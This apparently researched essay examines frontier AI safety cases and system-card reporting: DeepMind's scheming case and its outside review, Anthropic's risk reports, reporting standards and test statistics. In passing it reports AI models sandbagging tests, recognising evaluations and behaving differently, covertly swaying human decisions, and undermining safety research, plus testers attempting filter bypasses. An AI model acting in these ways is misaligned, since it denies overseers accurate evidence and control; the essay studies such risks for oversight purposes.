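Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram, with the top-level claim in a box and lines running down to the evidence. DeepMind drew one that doesn't match the text of its paper. In the text, the researchers repeatedly limit the claim to harm through scheming and call the model "almost certainly incapable" of it. The diagram leaves out both scheming and any doubt. The reviewers understood that DeepMind meant the broader wording, because it expected supervision to prevent severe harm of any kind. Even so, someone who saw only the diagram would dispute a different claim from someone who read the paper.

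The little evidence on whether readers understand an argument better as text or as a diagram comes from classrooms. In 2010, the psychologists Christopher Dwyer, Michael Hogan and Ian Stewart reported an experiment in which students studied an argument either as ordinary text or as a map of boxes and lines. The students with the map remembered more of the argument but understood it no better. A safety case is longer and more technical than the argument the students studied, and a map may put off people who have never seen one.

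Until someone tests this on safety cases, a developer could reasonably publish both, using the same wording for each claim. An indented outline like the one for the virus example shows the same structure as a diagram, and people using screen readers can follow it too.

### A premise that two accidents call into question

DeepMind's comparison with employees depends on the premise that people under ordinary supervision cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues looked for cases in which such people had done so. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a single bad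 change passed the ordinary checks without anyone needing to hide anything, and reached systems where it could do enormous damage.

The CrowdStrike case is the stronger of the two, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, and nobody died. DeepMind could also object that both cases were accidents, whereas its argument is about a model that means to do harm. That is a fair defence of the argument in the text, but not of the broader claim in the diagram.

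The reviewers briefly mention a third case, the French bank Société Générale, which is a better answer to the objection about accidents. In 2008 the bank lost about €4.9 billion because one of its traders had made huge unauthorised bets and hidden them. The trader deliberately deceived the people supervising him, and the reviewers doubt that this took the skill of the world's best deceivers.

DeepMind had labelled its evidence for this premise "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph that asserted the comparison. Writing the argument as separate claims made this gap easy to find, because the reviewers could check the paper for the evidence named in the label.

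People with no knowledge of AI could have raised the same objection with DeepMind, because the premise is a single sentence in everyday language. Hospital staff who worked through the CrowdStrike outage, for example, know from experience that an ordinary supervised company can cause severe harm.

### Defeaters and counter-cases

The reviewers then went through the argument line by line and listed 20 defeaters, or reasons to doubt it. DeepMind had already noted ten of them, for instance that a model works faster than people can check and that the company might supervise it less strictly to save money. The reviewers objected that DeepMind neither answered these ten doubts nor estimated how much risk they left, yet still concluded that its case would hold for the near future. Such a list can look candid to the public without showing whether any of the doubts should have changed the decision.

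Some of the new defeaters were about whether the test results supported the claim. The reviewers asked whether each result was more likely if DeepMind's claim was true than if it was false, which non-specialists can ask too. Gemini failed most of the situational awareness tests. This is what one would expect if it lacked that ability, but also if it was merely bad at using the software tools in the test. Nine of the eleven tests also posed much the same problem, in which the model had to realise that it couldn't finish a task without editing a configuration file. The reviewers therefore counted only about three distinct tests. They concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did not do these particular things, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the ability in real use.

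A list of twenty doubts doesn't show which ones matter most. So the reviewers also wrote counter-cases, which are arguments for the opposite side with their own claims and evidence. A counter-case doesn't have to prove that the model will cause harm. It only has to show that the developer has not established its conclusion. There were three:

- The tests cannot show that the ability is absent. A model might deliberately do badly in a test, which researchers call sandbagging, and DeepMind had no proof that Gemini hadn't.
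- DeepMind relied on human supervision that it never described. In one of its own tests, models influenced people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being detected.
- Testing a product is not enough without evidence about the company that runs it, such as how it controls updates and who has the power to stop a release.

The second counter-case seems the most useful to me, because DeepMind could respond by describing who supervises the model and how well they do it. The first is harder to act on. In it, the reviewers argue that systems able to cause severe harm normally need a failure probability of around one in a billion, which nobody can demonstrate by testing a system from the outside. Every frontier model fails by that standard, whatever its developer writes. The reviewers acknowledge that the shortcomings reflect the state of the field, not just DeepMind's work.

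Other researchers have suggested that developers or regulators should routinely weigh a "risk case" against the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that bodies such as Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. That history is a reason for caution about the name, but a written opposing argument may still be useful, and the review of DeepMind's case is some evidence that it helps.

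### What the reviewers ask developers to provide

Barrett and colleagues end with many pages of recommendations to developers. Much of what they ask for is specialist material, such as a log of every hazard with its causes and severity, a plan linking each safety requirement to a test, and access for reviewers to run the tests themselves. Other items would take a company only a page or two to write, and they would help public readers the most:

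- the decision that the case supports, and whether it justifies a release or is only a research sketch
- the exact version of the model and the setting in which people will use it
- the parts of the argument that the developer considers weakest
- the evidence that would weaken or overturn the conclusion
- the changes to the model or its use that would make the case invalid

The reviewers also want the company to be named as the author. DeepMind's case listed nine researchers instead, as a scientific paper would. The reviewers argue that the company takes responsibility for releasing the model, and that people find it uncomfortable to give and receive criticism as individuals. People who object also need a reply from somebody who can change the decision, and individual researchers often can't change it.

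The recommendations also treat review as an exchange in which the developer answers challenges and supplies missing information. The team had no such exchange, so it spent much of its time reconstructing things DeepMind may already have had, including a model of the system and a list of the ways it could cause harm. The team writes that with closer contact, it might have quickly rejected the case on the grounds it found very early and asked for the missing information. Many of its main objections came up in the first week of reading, though the members with the most experience of AI and safety work spotted the most.

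### Anthropic's eight numbered claims

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) gives eight numbered claims for its argument that misaligned models pose a low risk of catastrophe. In plainer words than the company's, they are:

1. Its models probably can't get round its checks without leaving evidence.
2. The misbehaviour it has already seen is unlikely to lead to catastrophe.
3. It is very unlikely that the models have a severe undiscovered fault that affects their behaviour in general.
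4. Severe undiscovered faults that appear only in particular situations carry little expected harm.
5. Anthropic would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of fault in claims 2 and 4.
6. It would be somewhat likely to prevent one from the kind of fault in claim 3.
7. It has considered enough of the ways in which harm could happen.
8. There is little risk that somebody has planted a fault on purpose.

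In the contents of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the first two numbered claims appear as "Prior expectations" and "Alignment assessment", which are topics that nobody can deny. The August headings are better because they are full sentences, so people can disagree with them after reading only the table of contents. They are still hard for most of the public to understand. Claim 3, for example, reads "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Phrases such as "somewhat likely" are also hard to prove wrong unless they come with a number.

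One reader soon posted an explanation of the argument online. According to the post, Anthropic divides the total risk into harm that arises by itself through one of eight pathways the company lists, harm that arises by itself in some other way, and harm that somebody engineers. Anthropic then splits the first part by type of fault and, for each type, multiplies roughly three factors: how likely the fault is, how much harm it would do, and how likely the company is to fail to stop it. A table in the post lists these factors and, for most of them, the number of the supporting claim.

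This exposed a gap. Anthropic argues that a general undiscovered fault is very unlikely (claim 3) and that the company might well stop the harm from one (claim 6). But the reader found no estimate of how much harm such a fault would do if nobody stopped it. The gap may not matter, since one can assume the worst, but without numbered claims it would have been very hard to find in 186 pages.

Because the claims were numbered, the reader could also point to where the argument was weak. Claim 7 seemed to rest only on Anthropic having thought hard and come up with no other pathways. Part of the support for claim 4 looked more like a rule of thumb, namely that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe and that current models aren't capable enough. One of the four reasons for claim 3 is that when Anthropic trained models to misbehave, the results were easy to notice. The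 reader found this weak on its own but thought the four reasons together made sense.

The most important weakness is that several of the later claims depend on claim 1, that the models can't conceal serious faults. Those later claims rest on Anthropic having looked for such faults and found none, which is reassuring only if claim 1 is true. If it is false, the reasons for claims 3 and 4 become much weaker. Anthropic puts this first in its list of limitations, but numbering the claims from one to eight makes them look separate, so the company should add a sentence stating which of them depend on the first.

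This reader was comfortable with formulas and patient enough for a very long report. The post shows what numbering lets such people do, and they can pass their findings on to others. Specialists have used the same text too. For example, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on the company's internal version.

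### When a safety case becomes paperwork

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated for the government and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had wasted the best opportunity to discover the design flaws behind the fire. They assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about thirty years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and did not tell its customer this when it presented the results.

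Haddon-Cave also criticised safety cases in general for being too long, using obscure language and giving trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Frontier AI documents may have the same faults. He still wanted safety cases, but short ones that were easy to understand and written by people who knew the aircraft.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that the task of showing that a system is safe leads people to look for evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. This confirmation bias affects even honest and competent engineers. She recommends having people try to show that the system is unsafe, and Barrett and colleagues adopted that attitude for their review.

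Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod's was a bad one. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely confirm what their authors already believed, and they think AI developers risk producing them by starting work on safety cases too late. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds into it are only part of the evidence. In AI safety cases, developers mostly argue that a finished model did nothing alarming when tested. That describes DeepMind's case well, but Anthropic's less so, because one of its reasons for claim 3 concerns how it trained the models.

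They reply similarly to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead. They think the purpose of a safety case is to gather evidence about risks throughout development. They are right about the purpose, but the Nimrod's safety case was supposed to be that kind of investigation too. The method was sound, but people who were already confident of the answer treated the work as a formality. AI companies are under commercial pressure to be confident as well.

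DeepMind's list of its own doubts partly supports Leveson's view. Its researchers acknowledged half of the defeaters that the outsiders later listed. The ones they missed included the lack of evidence that ordinary supervision prevents severe harm, and that their top-level claim was broader than the argument for it. To answer either of those, they would have had to find much better evidence or give up the claim as written.

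## Reporting test results that a reader can check

The outsiders who reviewed DeepMind's safety case could tell that eleven of its tests amounted to about three, because they knew what the model had to do in each one. Most readers of a system card want to know something simpler, whether a score is good news, and they can't tell from the score alone. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, got 60% on a set of unusual biology questions, up from 52% for the previous model. People with biology PhDs had scored 14% on a subset of the questions, which makes the result more striking than the modest gain suggests. Anthropic gives this comparison in the model's card and admits that it is unclear what score would mean danger.

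### What has to accompany a score

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting a test, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. STREAM stands for A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. This first version covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule) on chemical and biological weapons, but much of it would also apply to other dangers.

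| Group of criteria | What the developer should report | What a reader may wrongly assume without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance to the threat | Which danger the test stands for and why, what different scores would mean, and a sample question | That textbook knowledge is practical skill |
| Construction and grading | The number and format of questions, who wrote the answers, and how graders worked | That picking an answer from a list is as hard as finding one |
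| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards switched on, and the prompts and tools used | That the testers got the best out of the model |
| Results | Average or best scores, the number of runs, and a margin of uncertainty | That a small difference is real |
| Comparison | How well people did, who they were and how long they had | That 60% is a mediocre score |
| Interpretation | What the developer concluded, what would have changed its mind, and who disagreed | That the tests could have delayed the release |

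Elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance, is probably the item non-specialists are least likely to ask about. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to make a piece of code run faster. With Anthropic's standard supporting software, the model's best version ran 190 times faster, which the company equates to about eight hours of an expert's work. With experimental software, its best version ran 427 times faster. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speedup to 40 hours of work. A developer that had tried only the standard software would have greatly understated the model's ability without meaning to.

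A threshold means more if the developer sets it before the test, because people who have already seen a worrying score can usually find reasons to dismiss it. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer tells an outside body in advance how it will interpret scores on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A score below the 60% that science undergraduates get would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill. A higher score would lead to more testing, but it would be only weak evidence of expert skill because the test is much easier than real laboratory work.

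The developer should also say what results would have changed its decision, so that anyone can compare them with the actual results. In another of their examples, a company promises government testers that it will raise a model's risk rating if at least three of five things happen. One is that the model's help improves novices' results by 30 percentage points, and another is that testers get past the safeguards in 40% of attempts.

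STREAM scores only the reporting of tests, so a developer can get full marks for thoroughly describing a poor one. High marks therefore don't mean that a model is safe or that the tests were good, though a thorough description does at least let other people notice a poor test. STREAM also gives no credit for information that the developer has published elsewhere, so a developer can't expect readers to find the paper in which a test first appeared.

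### How published cards score

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to three model cards from spring 2025: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and they invited the companies to dispute the marks. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic graders, so at most 23 can apply to any one test.

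Even on their best-reported tests, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 reporting criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google 5 of 19. OpenAI's best was a test of laboratory protocols, but it met just 8 of 22 on a set of long questions about biological risk. Together, the three companies at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, so each could have improved a lot by copying the others. On a virology test that all three used, only Google gave labelled confidence intervals, but it left out the human experts' scores that the other two gave.

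The missing experts made a big difference to what Google's readers could learn. Its chart showed Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat ahead of earlier Gemini models on six tests. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from published studies, the model turned out to beat the experts on three tests and to be plausibly level with them on the other three. (On the virology test, the experts had taken a harder version, so that comparison flatters the model.)

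None of the companies gave a sample question, fully described its elicitation, or said what results would have overturned its conclusions. Anthropic came closest to doing the last by publishing thresholds for individual tests, but it did not say how many a model would have to cross. Reed and colleagues accept that a company may have good reasons to judge the evidence as a whole, but suggest that it still publish an indicative list of worrying results in advance and revise the list openly if it learns something new.

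These marks are for cards now well over a year old, and the researchers have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time. They also chose companies that were already among the most open about such tests.

### What a clean run shows

The number of trials matters most when nothing went wrong. Suppose a developer has a filter that blocks questions about growing dangerous viruses. Testers try 16 different ways to get past it, and none works. The filter may still fail quite often. If it let through 5% of such attempts, it would still have a 44% chance of blocking all 16.

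To find out how bad the filter could plausibly be, call its failure rate p. The chance that it holds once is 1 − p, and the chance that it holds n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians conventionally rule out a failure rate if it would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

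**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

| Attempts, all blocked | The true failure rate could be as high as | At that rate, the chance that somebody gets through in five tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 17% | 61% |
| 60 | 5% | 22% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives almost the same answer for all but the smallest tests. If one of the 16 attempts had succeeded, the limit would rise to about 26%, but calculating that takes longer. A developer would need about three billion trials without a failure to support the one-in-a-billion failure rate that DeepMind's reviewers had in mind, which helps explain why they thought nobody could demonstrate such a rate by testing.

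A card might describe the 16 attempts like this:

> Our filter blocks requests for help with dangerous viruses.

It would be more accurate to write:

> Testers tried 16 ways to get past our filter, and none worked. With so few attempts, the filter could still fail against up to 17% of attempts like these.

With the rest of what STREAM covers, and some more invented details, the passage might become:

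> We wanted to know whether someone with no laboratory training could get the model to explain why a virus culture had died. Two professional testers spent a week trying to get past the filter, using the same model and filter that customers will have. None of the 16 methods they tried worked, but with so few attempts, the filter could still fail against up to 17% of attempts like these. Five of the 16 had worked on our previous filter. Before the test, we told the AI Security Institute that a single success would delay the release.

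The passage is still short, but outsiders can now raise specific objections. A security researcher could reply that real attackers have months, not a week. A statistician could ask why the company stopped at 16 attempts when 300 would have brought the limit down to 1%.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble real use. A developer learns little more from sixteen small variations on one trick than from a single attempt, so a card should include the number of really different methods the testers tried.

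Scores close to a threshold need a margin of uncertainty. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 hard programming problems, just below its threshold of 22.5. If the 45 problems are treated as a sample of all work of that kind, the model's true success rate could be up to 15 percentage points above or below its 47% score, so the test can't show which side of the threshold the model is on. The result had little practical effect, because Anthropic had already adopted the security measures that crossing the threshold would require.

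### Tests that have stopped being informative

An easy test can help rule out a danger as long as models fail it. If a model can't answer simple questions about growing viruses, it is unlikely to be much help to somebody trying to grow one. Once models pass, the test is saturated, which means it can no longer rule out the danger. Passing doesn't show that the danger is real either, because the test was easy.

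Many of Anthropic's tests reached this point with Opus 4.6. On one set of research tasks the model scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 that the company had taken as the mark of an entry-level researcher. It was also the first Claude model to pass the thresholds on all six computational biology tasks. Anthropic wrote that most of its automated tests of AI research ability no longer gave useful evidence for ruling that ability out, and called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model". A reader who saw only a table of scores would have missed this.

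Saturation can also hide progress. In the o3 card, OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later published results for a harder version in which the model has to find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that both models may have reached the ceiling of the easier version. OpenAI had mentioned the format but not how it might affect the comparison.

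Test results can also mislead if a model can detect that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. A good result on an honesty test then shows only how the model behaves when it detects a test. Running more trials doesn't help, because the formula above gives an upper limit on the failure rate only for situations that the model would treat like the test.

Developers often measure whether a model recognises tests by counting how often it writes that it might be in one, but the count can mislead. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic compared Opus 4.6 with a variant that it had trained to refuse fewer requests. The variant mentioned testing less often, but Anthropic thought both versions recognised tests at a similar rate, "low but nontrivial". Its reasoning was that models tend to mention testing when they refuse something, and the variant refused less. A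 card should therefore say how often the model seemed to recognise each test, how the developer measured that, and whether the model behaved differently when it did.

### Anthropic's survey of 16 employees

Anthropic wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It treats that ability as an early warning that AI might speed up its own development, or research in other fields, faster than anyone can manage the risks. Most of its automated tests were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether the model, with better tools and software around it, could become a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months.

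Of the 16 participants, eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not said "unlikely". Several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five either had had a different or easier threshold in mind or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It therefore wrote in the system card's summary that 0 of 16 participants believed the model could be made into a replacement.

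The card gives the first answers one page after that summary, but the February risk report leaves them out. Anthropic wrote only, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." It rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low, based on this and some other evidence.

METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, reviewed that part of the risk report and published its findings in May. Anthropic had given it the survey questions and a description of the follow-up. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that one of the five employees never directly answered the question, even after Anthropic followed up. Anthropic had judged that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a "no". METR thought the published sentence was inaccurate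 and expected Anthropic to correct it.

The survey's answer options were a bigger problem. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% would have picked the same answer as someone who put it at 49%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, which is not very low, the result would still have been 0 out of 16.

METR also thought the survey might have nudged people towards reassuring answers. Anthropic told employees at the start that the survey was a main input for "ruling out or in" the higher risk level, and put the key question in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". It followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but had seen only summaries of the conversations. METR also doubted that people can judge such things accurately, because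 its own experiments had made it sceptical of what programmers report about AI's effects on their work.

METR classed the answer options as a significant issue and the small sample as a minor one, even though the small sample is the easiest weakness to spot. That seems right, because asking 160 people the same question would have left the same gap between 0% and 50%. The formula for clean runs doesn't apply here, because the 16 responses were employees' opinions about one model, not trials of it.

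Some of METR's objections were to Anthropic's argument, so better survey answers would not have resolved them. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields without arguing that AI would automate it first. It also considered only full automation, although progress could still speed up dramatically if AI did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people set the direction.

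METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It had tested the model itself, and the public had by then used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it was automating research. But METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if the original risk report had been its only evidence. In March, METR (2026) had also agreed with Anthropic's view of the risk that the same model might sabotage the company's work, but it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for several weeks without a major incident.

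Anthropic could have described the survey accurately in about the same space:

> Eleven of 16 staff put the chance below 50%, three thought it likely and two thought the model could already do the job. When we contacted the other five, four then put the chance below 50% and one did not answer directly. We did not ask anyone whether the chance was far below 50%.

This version makes "very low" much harder to believe. For future surveys, METR recommends an option such as "less than 1%" or letting people enter any percentage, more neutral wording, more participants, and a description of how long each participant had used the model. Anthropic also didn't set in advance how many people would have to say yes. It wrote that it would broadly expect many to do so if a model had really reached the level. Five out of 16 might have counted as "many", but readers can't check that without a number fixed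 beforehand.

### Results that outsiders cannot reproduce

Readers who doubt a score may hope that someone independent can rerun the test. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), from the Norwegian research institute Simula, examined how far the card allows this. Simula compared the June 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models.

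Simula found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results. Some depend on the company's internal testing software or its own scoring methods. Others need a very large computing budget or settings that customers can't use. OpenAI and Google have similar practices, but Anthropic discloses more than they do about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination, which is when a model has seen test questions during training. However, it had stopped disclosing some details about contamination and had added a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on certain advanced tasks without telling the user. An outsider who got a lower score than Anthropic did might not know whether Anthropic's result was wrong or the safeguard had interfered.

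Simula also criticised how the card presents bad news. The British AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to undermine safety research tasks. Anthropic included the finding, but under a reassuring headline. Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Readers who stop at a misleading headline will be misled, so a developer should also put its worst result in the summary.

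Independent testing companies like Vals AI could not test Mythos 5 because Anthropic hadn't released it to the public, and they had trouble even with Fable 5, the version that Anthropic did release. Filters screened each question and either refused the risky ones or passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI, Vals AI gave Fable 5 two scores on a set of graduate-level science questions. It scored 93%, which ranked second, when the weaker model answered the questions that Fable 5 had refused, and 56%, which ranked 94th, when refusals counted as wrong answers. Both scores are accurate, but a card that gives either one should state how refusals were counted.

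Small errors in a system card can also make a test harder to repeat. Anthropic added a list of corrections to its *System Card* (2026) for the two models two days after publishing it. One changed the setting at which Fable 5 had done best in a test from "max effort" to "high effort". Anyone who had repeated the test at "max effort" would probably have got a lower score without knowing why.

The problem extends well beyond frontier safety tests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model and measure lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt or the settings. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same combination, outsiders had supplied 16.6% of these details and developers none. The data come from a shared online collection,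 so some of the missing details may exist elsewhere.

Reuel and colleagues had results from only one source for 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, so they could not compare those results with anyone else's. In about half of the cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% margin. Readers should therefore treat a score that only the developer has reported as provisional.

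A developer can't give everyone its internal tools or computing budget. But it could publish a second score next to each headline score, from a scaled-down version of the test that outsiders can run on the public model. If they reproduced the second score, they would have some reason to believe the headline score.

### Whether to publish the questions

To check a test properly, outsiders need to see the questions. But once the questions are public, they can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well from memory. Some biology questions are also dangerous in themselves.

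Keeping test questions secret also makes the results harder for outsiders to interpret. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported results on 33 private questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues point out that readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan something difficult. They think a single sample question would have made this much clearer, with far less risk of contamination than publishing the whole set. McCaslin and colleagues show how to remove the dangerous parts of a question while still letting readers see how hard it is. They also want the developer to say how typical the sample is, for instance that it is harder than 54% of the other questions, because a company could otherwise pick one that makes the test look harder than it was.

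Outside testers also need to keep some of their questions private. Anthropic required all users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified tests under that rule because Anthropic would have had a copy of its private questions. This preserved the test's value but left the public without a verified score for Fable 5.

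The best arrangement for most tests is probably to publish one typical question, let an independent body see the rest, and release the full set once the test is retired. Anthropic said it was retiring one of its saturated sets of research tasks and would probably drop others. Keeping those secret protects very little, since models already pass them and most contain nothing dangerous. Publishing them would come too late to affect the decision about Opus 4.6, but it would let outsiders judge whether the company had set its thresholds fairly. One of those thresholds, a score of 0.6 that supposedly marked an entry-level researcher, rested on the judgement of the person who designed the test.

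## Saying how likely harm is and how sure the developer is

Tests show what a model did under particular conditions. The developer still has to judge how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe in real use, and how strongly the developer's argument supports that probability. Developers often use a single word, such as "low", to express both the probability and their confidence in it.

### The forecast and the forecaster

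Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, use a weather forecast to explain the difference. If a forecaster predicts a sunny day, and such predictions have been wrong one time in twenty, the forecaster can add, "I am 95% confident in this forecast." The 95% describes how good the forecaster's methods are. The forecaster could also say this about a forecast that is itself a probability, such as a 70% chance of sun.

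In a safety case, the forecast is the top-level claim. A developer can claim that its model poses no cyber risk, which is hard to support, or that the chance of harm above a certain size is no more than some figure, which is weaker but easier to support. Readers need to know both the claim and how confident the developer is in it to tell whether the developer has made a strong claim with little support or a weaker claim with more.

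The two can come apart. METR, for example, accepted Anthropic's February rating for automated research but not the argument behind it.

Doubt about an argument should also raise the overall estimate of harm. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained why in a 2010 paper on unlikely disasters, using the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. Suppose a developer argues that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10 million per year and is 95% confident in the argument. If the argument is wrong, the chance might be 1 in 10,000. The overall chance is then:

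**0.95 × 0.0000001 + 0.05 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.000005**

That is about 1 in 200,000, or 50 times the figure in the claim, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% doubt about the argument. A developer in this position should work on the argument, because refining its estimate to 1 in 20 million would gain it very little.

### Seven parts at 99.3%

Barrett and colleagues calculated what it would take to be 95% confident in a small fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. The fragment had seven parts, and the claim had support only if all seven were true. If the parts are independent, their confidences multiply, so each part needs 99.3%:

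**0.993^7 ≈ 0.95**

Confidence drops quickly when the parts are weaker or more numerous.

| Confidence in each part | Seven parts | Twenty parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99.3% | 95% | 87% |
| 95% | 70% | 36% |
| 90% | 48% | 12% |

Barrett and colleagues think developers would find it very hard to be 99.3% sure of each part, especially parts that depend on a judgement about the future. A complete safety case would also have far more than seven parts.

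"Independent" means that learning that one part is false doesn't change how likely the others are to be false. A developer who doesn't assume independence can add up the doubts about each part. Seven doubts of 0.7% make 4.9%, which leaves 95.1% confidence even in the worst case, where no two parts fail together. If the parts always failed together, confidence would be 99.3%. So dependence can lower confidence only slightly, as long as the seven figures are right.

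The bigger danger is that all seven figures depend on the same assumption. Suppose they all depend on the model not hiding its abilities during tests, and the developer is only 90% sure that it wasn't. If the argument fails without that assumption, confidence in the whole argument falls to about 86%.

Several reasons for the same claim can instead support it more strongly than any one of them alone. Anthropic relied on this in August to claim that a severe undiscovered general fault is "very unlikely", although two of the four supporting claims use only "unlikely" and the other two "somewhat unlikely". This can be reasonable. If four independent checks would each miss such a fault one time in three, all four would miss it only one time in 81. But a model that recognised tests and behaved well in them might pass several checks for that one reason, so the developer should explain how independent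 its supporting claims are.

When part of a safety argument turns out to be false, the claim loses its support but may still be true, so 95% confidence in the argument does not mean a 5% chance of catastrophe.

### What readers understand by "very unlikely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate science for governments, defines its probability words numerically, so "very likely" means above 90% and "very unlikely" means below 10%. In 2009, the psychologists David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked 223 volunteers to read sentences from the panel's reports and estimate the probabilities the sentences were meant to convey. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also consult the panel's table of definitions, and others saw a numerical range beside each word.

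The volunteers took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the panel intended and "very unlikely" to mean a higher one, even when they had the table. Their interpretations were closer to the panel's when the sentence itself included the range. Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in 2014 with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries, reading in 17 languages.

In 2019, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 924 people, using American intelligence agencies' definitions. With no definitions shown, people's interpretations matched the official meaning 32% of the time. Putting the range in brackets after each word raised this to 66%. Definitions that people had to click on or hover over made little difference. So if an AI developer defines "very low" in a glossary on page 20, most readers will probably keep using their own meaning.

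Official definitions differ too. The intelligence agencies define "very unlikely" as 5% to 20%, while the climate panel's upper limit is 10%. A reader who applied the panel's definition to Anthropic's claim would think the company allowed up to a 10% chance that its models have a severe undiscovered fault, though Anthropic may mean much less. Adam Harris and Adam Corner found in 2011 that people also take the same low-probability phrase to mean a higher probability when the outcome is worse.

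### Percentages of what?

Numbers can confuse people as well. In 2005, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. The standard answer is that it rains on three out of ten days with such a forecast. New York was the only city where most people chose it. Many other people thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the region. An AI developer that reports a 5% failure rate should say whether it means 5% of attempts, users or days.

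Gigerenzer recommends natural frequencies, which are counts of cases from a single starting group. In 1998, he and Ulrich Hoffrage asked 48 doctors to work out how likely a patient with a positive test was to have a disease, using several different problems. The doctors got 10% of the problems right when given percentages and 46% right when given natural frequencies. A later meta-analysis of 35 studies by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found a smaller improvement, from about 4% correct answers to 24%.

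The format suits AI safeguards well. Suppose a filter catches 90% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, which sounds as though most flagged conversations are dangerous. In natural frequencies, the same filter looks different:

> Of every 100,000 conversations, 10 are dangerous. The filter flags 9 of them. It also flags about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flagged conversation in 100 is dangerous.

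It suits catastrophes much less well, because nobody has a record of 10 million comparable years to count them in. "One year in 10 million" may suggest that such a record exists, so the developer should add that the figure is a judgement.

### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

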